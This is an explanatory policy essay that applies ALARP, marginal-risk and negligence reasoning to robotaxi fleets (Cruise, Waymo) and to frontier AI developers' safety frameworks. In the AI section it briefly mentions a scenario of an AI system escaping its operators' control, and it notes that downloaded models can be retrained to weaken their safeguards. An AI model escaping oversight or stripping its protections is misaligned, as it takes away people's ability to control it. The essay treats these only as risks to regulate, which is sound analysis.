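Some faults are in parts that a company cannot replace once the vehicle is built. If the sensor needs a different vehicle body, the company must either delay by a year or build a generation of taxis without the sensor, and the eight-year calculation applies.

In other cases the company can fix the fault later, but at a much higher cost. Suppose the sensor costs £6 million a year when built into the car and £25 million a year when added later. At £25 million, the company could refuse it under a factor of 10. By launching without the sensor, it could therefore avoid a measure that ALARP required at the design stage. HSE expects owners of existing plant to look for partial solutions and alternatives when the full measure is impracticable, but these may achieve less. A regulator can prevent this by making the upgrade, by a set date, a condition of the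 original permission.

A duty to improve cannot prevent a disaster that happens before anyone finds the fault. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a defect in the fleet's shared software will kill 1,000 people in the first year, and another year of testing would remove the defect. The testing prevents ten deaths on average and the delay causes eight, so waiting saves a net two lives on average by the time the fleet starts work. The estimate of 1 in 100 would be very uncertain, and HSE's framework calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows and where the consequences could be irreversible or harm future generations.

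### The Cruise accident

Kalra and Groves warned that public reaction to one crash could halt the self-driving car industry. Kalra thought the cars should probably launch when their driving was between slightly better than the average human's and nearly perfect.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested that warning. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

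California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

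Cruise lost its permits even though, only days before the crash, it had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. In November it recalled 950 cars for the necessary fix, a modest software update to keep them stationary after a similar crash. An ALARP review should cover what a car does after it hits someone, so a stricter process before launch might have spared the pedestrian the second injury while delaying the company only slightly.

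The industry did not stop after the Cruise crash. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. Carmakers also survived an earlier setback, when air bags injured people. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that safer designs overcame that problem. But the Cruise case is a poor guide to what would happen after a worse crash, or one that people blamed on the technology rather than on a company's dishonesty.

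The number of lives lost after a disaster depends heavily on how far the reaction spreads. If a disaster took the hypothetical fleet off the road for two years, 16 more people would die, twice as many as if the launch were delayed by a year. On these grounds, launching early would be worse than waiting only if it raised the chance of such a suspension by more than 50 percentage points. If the disaster also stopped other fleets totalling ten times the size of this one, an increase of less than 5 points would be enough.

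### Whether companies keep improving after launch

Launching early saves the most lives only if the company keeps making the system safer afterwards. A company with paying customers has less to gain from another safety measure than a company still waiting for permission to launch, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a service that people use every day. But lawsuits, bad publicity and the need for permits in new cities give the company reasons to keep improving safety.

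There is little evidence on which of these matters more. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The lower rate is consistent with Waymo still improving, although a change in where the taxis drive could also lower it. Waymo is also under unusually close public scrutiny while it seeks to expand.

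ALARP is a continuing duty, and HSE tells its inspectors of hazardous installations to expect companies to adopt new safety technology unless the companies can show "unequivocally" that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A company can still weaken that duty by understating how long it will keep its equipment. The MOD slides warn that repeated extensions of service life can invalidate earlier cost-benefit analyses. Suppose adding the sensor to existing taxis costs £30 million once, and the company says it will scrap them in a year. The benefit is £2 million, so with a factor of 10 the company must spend up to £20 million, and it may refuse. If it then runs the taxis for five years, the limit rises to £100 million, and it should have fitted the sensor at the start. An inspector who accepts the refusal needs to record the scrapping date and reopen the decision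 if the company changes it.

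## Whether less harm overall excuses harm that could have been avoided

Simon Burton, writing for the University of York, describes an automated car that is unusually likely to hit highway workers but could cause far fewer deaths than human drivers. He argues that engineers still have a duty to minimise any risk that a more rigorous development process would avoid, however rarely the hazard arises.

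Suppose the hypothetical taxi fleet has this fault and kills 4 people a year, one of them a highway worker. Human drivers would kill 12 people a year, including one highway worker every five years.

The workers' families could object to how the risk is distributed, since highway workers now die five times as often while other people are safer. They could also object that the company could have prevented most of these deaths cheaply, perhaps by training its software on more images of people in high-visibility clothing.

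Either complaint can be justified without the other. If human drivers had killed two workers a year, the taxis would have halved the workers' risk, but the company would still have neglected a cheap remedy. If nobody had known how to make the software recognise the workers, the company would not have neglected a cheap remedy, but the workers would still be in more danger than before.

Waymo's taxis have had a related fault. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

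### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Koopman and Widen argue that net risk, the total harm compared with human driving, should not be the only measure of safety. Net risk is one of their six criteria, and ALARP would capture some of the others.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would ALARP capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than human drivers cause in comparable vehicles and conditions | No, because ALARP uses no human baseline |
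| Risk transfer | No net shift of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups | Only if a practicable measure would prevent the shift, or someone's risk exceeds the upper limit |
| Negligent driving | Almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person, and good defensive driving | Mostly |
| Industry standards | Conformance with the industry's own safety standards | Yes, where the regulator recognises them as good practice |
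| Risk of each behaviour | No unreasonable risk, or risk that is ALARP, for each behaviour separately | Yes |
| Ethics and equity | Openness about crashes, clear accountability and no scapegoats | Partly, because the duty falls on the company |

Koopman and Widen insist on comparable vehicles because of what they call a risk subsidy, in which other safety features offset the added risk of automation. For example, self-driving cars could have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average car only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car would then be safer still with a person driving it. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature had about 11 percent more crashes with the feature on than off, although their cars were still much safer than the national average. An ALARP review should catch this, since switching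 the feature off costs very little.

The last criterion includes avoiding a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure. In 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the driver was not paying attention and that the company's safety culture had serious faults. The driver received supervised probation, while the company settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. ALARP would make it harder for a company to shift responsibility in this way, but it does not require a company to publish its crash reports, nor does it determine whose neighbourhood the company may use for testing.

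In a later essay, Koopman argues that regulators still need to compare automated cars with human drivers. Suppose every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers are older and safer, but a regulator might find no specific fault to order the maker to fix. The fleet could also pass an ALARP test, because it passes if nobody can name a practicable improvement.

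Koopman also imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone they kill is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this, which seems right. But the example combines both complaints. If no engineer could have prevented the crashes, some people would accept the cars because they save 30,000 lives a year. If the cars ran red lights but killed people of all ages, the obvious response would be to make them stop at red lights.

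#### Could the extra conditions cost lives?

Defenders of the better-than-human bar can reply that each new condition could block a system that saves lives. Koopman answers that each condition is only a minimum, and that a car that meets them all can be deployed before it is perfect. But Koopman concedes that requiring all the conditions may save fewer lives at first, and Koopman and Widen concede that limiting risk transfer may reduce the technology's safety benefit.

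How many lives would be lost by imposing a condition depends on whether the company can meet it. If the company can retrain its software to recognise highway workers, a regulator can require it to do so and the fleet will still save at least eight lives a year. If nobody can fix the fault, a strict ban on moving risk between groups would lose all eight of those lives. The reply is therefore a strong objection to an absolute ban, but a weak objection to a duty to remove faults that are cheap to fix. A regulator could also keep the taxis off highways with roadworks, which would lose only part of the benefit.

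Much of Koopman and Widen's case is also a prediction that the public will not accept certain outcomes. They may be right, but people can reject something for bad reasons, so public rejection would not show that the outcomes are wrong.

### Adding up lives or justifying the risk to each person

Suppose the fleet reduces total deaths from 12 to 4 a year, but cyclists' deaths rise from 2 to 3. For simplicity, assume that 100,000 people travel only by bicycle and a million people never cycle.

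| Group | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with the fleet | Change in each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 cyclists | 2 | 3 | Up 10 in a million |
| 1,000,000 other people | 10 | 1 | Down 9 in a million |

Utilitarians count each death the same, whoever dies, so they think the official should allow the fleet and save eight people a year. They can still object to avoidable deaths, because a cheap improvement for cyclists would lower the total further. They don't object to the shift of risk in itself.

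T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares objections one person at a time, so the small objections of many people cannot combine to outweigh one person's large objection. Suppose we measure objections by changes in risk. The fleet raises each cyclist's risk of death by 10 in a million and lowers everyone else's by 9 in a million. Each cyclist's objection to the fleet is then slightly stronger than any other person's objection to refusing it, so the official should refuse it, even though eight more people will die each year as a result.

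That result depends on the number of cyclists. If there were 200,000 cyclists and the same number of deaths, each cyclist's risk would rise by only 5 in a million, and the official should allow the fleet. The result also depends on comparing risks in advance, which Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). If we compare the deaths themselves, the extra cyclist who dies has no stronger objection than any of the nine people who would have died without the taxis, so it is hard to see why the official should not choose the option with fewer deaths.

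In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. Taken strictly, that right would forbid almost everything, including driving, so Hansson allows a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary driving can qualify because drivers endanger one another and each gains the freedom to drive.

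The cyclists in the example gain nothing from the taxis, so the fleet fails Hansson's test whether there are 100,000 cyclists or 200,000. But real cyclists also walk and ride in cars. If a cyclist shared fully in the other group's protection, their risk would rise by 10 in a million and fall by 9 in a million, and a cheap ride home at night might make up the difference. The company could also help cyclists by keeping its taxis away from busy cycle routes or paying for separate lanes.

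Now suppose that a cheap detector would prevent the extra cyclist's death. A utilitarian would want it unless the money could save more people elsewhere. Under Scanlon's test, the cyclists' objection to going without the detector is much stronger than the company's objection to paying for it. Under Hansson's, a system that endangers cyclists to save the company a trivial sum is hard to call fair. The three views therefore largely agree about risk that is cheap to avoid, although they disagree about moving unavoidable risk onto cyclists.

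ALARP reflects that agreement but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Each cyclist's yearly risk from the fleet is 30 in a million, well below the British limit for the public, so the fleet meets ALARP if no further measure is reasonably practicable. Britain's draft principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group could stop the fleet. So would a rule in a 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, that no category of road user should face more harm even if total harm falls.

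### Why a good average does not answer a negligence claim

Negligence means failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A court therefore looks at what the defendant did or failed to do in the case before it. Koopman and Widen point out that someone who has saved 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a clean record for 40 years is still liable for running a red light while drunk, although the record may affect the sentence.

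The American judge Learned Hand put the test into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose that better training data would cost the taxi company £200,000 a year and prevent the death of one highway worker a year, which officials value at about £2 million. The burden is a tenth of the expected harm, so leaving the training out is negligent. The eight lives that the fleet saves appear nowhere in the calculation, because the fleet would save them with or without the training.

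Hand's formula is less demanding than ALARP. It works like an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the company could leave out the £6 million sensor, which ALARP would require with a disproportion factor of 10. But courts rarely do the arithmetic, and American courts often treat an unexcused traffic violation as negligence in itself, without weighing costs.

Koopman and Widen want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. They also warn against treating a lack of blame as proof of safety. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, yet the driver behind would usually be blamed. Their test would therefore count every crash and separately compare the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault.

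A similar issue arose in California on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A court would ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing them, as the Scottish court expected of the driver in *Jackson v Murray*.

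Very heavy damages for negligence could keep a life-saving fleet off the road, because the company may have to pay for deaths its taxis cause but earns nothing for the deaths they prevent. Holding companies liable only for failing to take precautions that were worth taking reduces that danger. A legislature could also exempt automated vehicles from ordinary negligence law, but it would then need another way to compensate victims and make companies fix avoidable faults.

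### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis began driving past such buses, although by Waymo's figures the fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software is designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it sometimes treated a taxi that had stopped or slowed for a school bus as an obstruction, so the taxi drove on.

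Waymo later identified the first case as one on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 2 December Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. In its public statement, the company spoke of "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

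A comparison based on crashes would have missed the fault, because nobody was hit. Yet the taxis were endangering children, and engineers wrote a correction within weeks. ALARP is meant to catch this kind of risk. NHTSA also judges risk one behaviour at a time, so Waymo's good overall record did not settle whether the fault was acceptable.

The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

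Those five drivers show that people break this rule too, so a taxi that occasionally passed buses might still do better than human drivers. But their behaviour is no reason to leave a weakness in the taxi. One of the company's remote assistants made the mistake, so a search for software faults alone would have missed it. An ALARP review would also cover the remote assistants, and whether the taxis should run near schools when buses are loading. Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides at those times. Agreeing would cost the company some fares, and an inspector could weigh that loss against the risk to the children.

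Counts of the incidents differ. Education Week reports 23 in Austin by late January, while Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 there and six in Atlanta. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA had announced no conclusion by early December.

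### How much safety the public wants

Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged whether they would accept various levels of risk from self-driving vehicles, and others judged the same levels for human-driven ones. The researchers compared the levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Their risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

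If human drivers cause 12 deaths, a fleet four to five times as safe would cause 2.4 to 3, and one a hundred times as safe would cause 0.12. The taxi fleet that causes 4 deaths would fail even the lower standard, but with the extra sensor it would just pass.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of the reasons behind such demands, with 4,566 participants in total. The studies found that people distrust algorithms, that most people think they drive better than average, and that these attitudes are hard to change. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will see a car that is 40 percent safer than average as less safe than their own driving.

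In Britain too, people's stated willingness to use an automated vehicle depends heavily on how its safety compares with a human driver's. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 3.7 percent of respondents said they would use one that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share was 36.8 percent if the vehicle was as safe, 56.5 percent if it was slightly safer and about three quarters if it was much safer.

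The same consultancy helped run workshops for the British government, which published the results in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants saw road casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed how automated vehicles should handle particular situations. They answered surveys before and after the workshops.

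| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard. Support for "careful and competent" grew after the organisers showed them a graph that placed this standard well above average, so part of the increase reflects how the organisers explained the phrase. One rural non-driver still objected to basing the standard on "humans and what humans do". An urban non-driver thought automated cars deserved some of the leniency that society gives people. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the researchers did not try to estimate national opinion.

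#### Should these preferences bind a regulator?

A regulator who adopted the four-times standard would keep the fleet with four deaths a year off the road, and eight more people would die each year. The surveys are weak grounds for adopting it. The DG Cities survey measured only willingness to use a robotaxi, and people who don't want to ride in one can decline. A driver's inflated opinion of their own skill is also a poor reason to deny someone else a safer ride.

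Pedestrians and cyclists have a better claim to be heard because they cannot opt out of sharing the road. Their views on who should bear the risk also reflect more than a misunderstanding of statistics. Scanlon's and Hansson's tests both depend on what a particular person could reasonably be asked to accept, and officials cannot determine that from the death toll alone. A regulator should therefore consider people's reasons without treating the multiple they name in a survey as a legal limit.

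Some of what the workshop participants wanted would lead to few or no extra deaths. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information from manufacturers and expected companies to keep improving safety after launch. A government could meet those wishes and still let the 4-death fleet run if it had independent inspectors check the company's figures and its reasons for leaving out the sensor.

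## Applying the two rules to developers of general-purpose AI

A driverless taxi does one job, and officials know roughly how many people die when humans do it. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind popular chatbots, writes software, answers medical questions and summarises contracts, often for people who otherwise wouldn't have asked anyone. Its developer has no single human safety record to beat because the model doesn't replace any particular worker.

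The comparison with people still works for a single use, such as diagnosis, where a hospital can compare the model's diagnoses with those of its doctors. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model for all uses at once, including criminal ones, and a good record in hospitals is no evidence of how much the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

When a driving system outperforms people, it usually does less harm too, but a general-purpose model can outperform people and do more harm, because many of its most useful abilities are also dangerous. For example, a model that outperforms any chemist at designing molecules could help a poisoner as well as a drug company.

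There is also little or no record of humans causing the worst harms. Terrorists have used chemical weapons, so analysts can at least estimate how often people carry out such attacks without AI. They have no such history for an AI system escaping its operators' control, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats that scenario as having no baseline.

### Marginal risk

Developers therefore tend to ask about a new model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists. Analysts using the 2025 methodology first estimate each step of an attack without language models, drawing on historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers. They then estimate the same steps with a model's help and take the difference as the marginal risk.

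The answer depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a mass poisoning is 10 in 100,000 if attackers have only books and search engines, 30 in 100,000 if they can also use the AI models already on sale, and 31 in 100,000 if they can also use a new one. The new model adds 21 in 100,000 to the risk if the baseline is books and search engines, but only 1 in 100,000 if the baseline includes the models already on sale.

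It makes sense to measure marginal risk, because keeping a model off the market protects nobody if attackers can find everything it offers with a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with that baseline. A comparison on release day may also miss later dangers, because users can retrain a downloaded model and weaken its protections.

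When developers repeat the comparison with a moving baseline, small permitted increases in risk can compound. If each new model may add up to 5 percent to the risk from the models before it, the total risk could reach 2.7 times its starting level after 20 releases and more than 11 times after 50, even if every developer obeyed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk grow exponentially.

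A marginal-risk rule that allows small increases lets risk rise with every release. GAMAB, the French railway principle that each new system must be at least as good as the existing ones, would prevent this if applied strictly.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also warn that if a company's baseline includes the models it expects its competitors to release, it may behave recklessly partly because it expects them to be reckless too. They advise stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

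A fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, prevents the drift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, objects that this could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on. It also acknowledges that marginal comparisons can lead to "risk creep".

### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers publish a framework that describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The Forum's survey of its members' frameworks shows how each handles the baseline. The entries for companies other than Anthropic come from that survey, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

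| Company | Comparison | Conditions or detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable ones | Must confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | May make its measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | May adjust security for a model no more capable than widely available ones that have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm |
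| Meta | Looks for "net new" outcomes | Counts other companies' frontier models among the existing tools |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Look for help beyond what existing tools provide | Microsoft includes open-weight models among those tools |
| Anthropic | Assesses absolute risk, but may also argue from marginal risk | Needs higher approval if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why the company no longer commits to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It has therefore separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's earlier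 commitment was less absolute than this account suggests, since the Forum records that the policy let the company reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

The new policy includes some protection against risk creep. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must both approve the risk report. One threshold, for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, is still set by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

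Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it does not promise to do so, and outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not keep. But in its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

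#### The European code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires a company to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and give its reasons for going ahead.

The code also makes an allowance for models similar to ones already judged safe. This comparison is easier to defend than one with a rival's product, because the older model has passed an assessment. Risk could still rise gradually if each newly approved model became the reference for the next and assessors overlooked small increases.

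### What an ALARP duty would require

Under ALARP, a developer would have to list every further measure that could make the model safer and justify each one it left out. Anthropic's policy instead requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a model could pass that test even if the company had left out a cheap safeguard.

#### The duty-holder

The developer is the natural duty-holder because it controls the model's training, safeguards, security and terms of access. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on the model would have its own duty for the tool. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer control the copies, so it would have to take almost all of its precautions before release.

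A criminal who misuses a model and the developer who built it can share responsibility for the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. The developer's share would cover what it can control, such as whether its filters are easy to evade.

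#### Good practice

In an ordinary British factory, recognised good practice settles most ALARP questions. No regulator has yet set out equivalent good practice for frontier AI. An inspector could start with measures that some developers already use. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises automatic filters on conversations, checks on users who receive exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model.

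*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 percent. The scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or break, but they suggest that most developers could promise much more by adopting commitments other companies have already made.

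Following common practice would not be enough if the whole industry were careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A British inspector could likewise ask a developer why it rejected a cheap measure that a competitor uses.

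#### The possible measures

| Measure | How it lowers risk | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps some dangerous knowledge out of the model | Filtering work and lost useful knowledge |
| Testing | Finds dangerous abilities before people rely on the model | Staff, computing and delay |
| Safeguards during use | Block or detect dangerous requests | Refusals of legitimate requests |
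| Security | Makes the model harder to steal | Equipment and slower research |
| Staged release | Exposes problems while few people have access | Fewer customers at first |
| Waiting | Gives the developer and others time to prepare | Delayed income and benefits |

Safety engineers prefer measures built into the design, because added guards can fail. Filtering the training data comes closest to this, but Ziosi and colleagues report that it appears better at removing complex scientific knowledge than at removing simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

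The duty would also begin long before release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers whose safety cases rest mainly on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in test flights. A developer would likewise have to justify its choice of data, its training methods and its use of the model inside the company.

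#### The judge

At present the company usually judges its own risk assessments. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy decide whether an assessment is adequate, though extra approval is needed for marginal-risk arguments. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, but a full outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

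An ALARP duty would need an inspector who could see the list of rejected measures and order the company to adopt one. The inspector would also have to check the company's risk estimates, since a lower estimate makes it easier to justify refusing any safeguard. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the overall estimate to a convenient answer. One might assess how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

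### Whether the 1974 Act already applies

A developer in Britain may already have a duty of this kind. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers risks to non-employees from the way an employer runs its business, and it makes no exception for software companies. A prosecutor would have to prove that the business exposed people to a risk, but not that anyone was hurt.

The Act covers health and safety, so it could apply to a model that helps someone make poison but not to one that commits fraud or rejects job applicants unfairly. It would also be hard to apply to a company that trains and runs its models abroad, even if people in Britain use them.

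The duty is most doubtful when someone misuses the model. A developer could argue that the danger comes from the criminal, not from how it runs its business. A prosecutor could reply that a company that left explosives in an unlocked shed would expose its neighbours to risk, even if a thief had to set them off. The prosecutor's argument is stronger for a model that gives detailed help with a weapon than for one that repeats a textbook. No court appears to have decided this, so a British developer cannot safely assume either that it has the duty or that it does not.

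### Putting figures on the duty

Suppose that a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that a new safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard would prevent half a death a year on average. At £2 million for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £10 million a year on it. The limit changes in proportion to the original chance:

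| Yearly chance of the disaster | Average deaths prevented a year | Most the company must spend a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | £1 billion |

The company in the last row would have to stop even if it spent £1 billion on the safeguard and halved the chance of disaster. Britain's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Without the safeguard, this disaster would be 50 times as likely as that limit allows and would kill 200 times as many people.

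The company in the middle row might have to stop too. Koessler and colleagues cite a British criterion for transporting dangerous substances, under which a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The company's model creates the same chance of 10,000 deaths. A Swiss criterion for fixed installations and tunnels sets the unacceptable level for 1,000 deaths at 1 in a billion, so the limit depends heavily on the choice of precedent.

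Limits on the risk to each person would not adequately limit the risk of a large disaster. If a disaster that killed 10,000 people at random had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, each of Britain's roughly 70 million people would face a yearly risk of 1 in 70 million, far below the 1 in a million that British regulators regard as broadly acceptable. Even a 1 in 100 chance would put each person's risk at only 1 in 700,000. A duty for AI developers would therefore need a limit on the risk of large disasters as well as limits on individual risk.

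#### When nobody knows the probability

The three rows could describe three experts' opinions of the same model. The most the company must spend would then range from £100,000 to £1 billion a year, a ten-thousandfold difference. Changing the disproportion factor from 10 to 3 would matter very little in comparison.

Averaging the opinions does not help much. If the three experts are equally credible, the average chance is about 1 in 300 and the spending limit is about £337 million, almost all of it due to the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If officials instead gave that expert a 1 percent chance of being right and the most optimistic expert a 99 percent chance, the limit would fall to about £10 million. The argument over the taxi's sensor could depend on whether it cost £6 million or £60 million, but here the cost of the safeguard is often the best-known figure in the calculation.

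An inspector can still use the formula to work out how likely the disaster must be before the company has to adopt a safeguard. If the safeguard costs £1 million a year, the company can refuse it only if the chance of the disaster is below 1 in 100,000, and it would have to show why it is confident of that. This is a demanding test for cheap measures, and nobody needs an exact probability to apply it. A safeguard costing £1 billion would be required only if the risk were so high that the company should not be running the model at all.

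#### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The main drawback of some measures is delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

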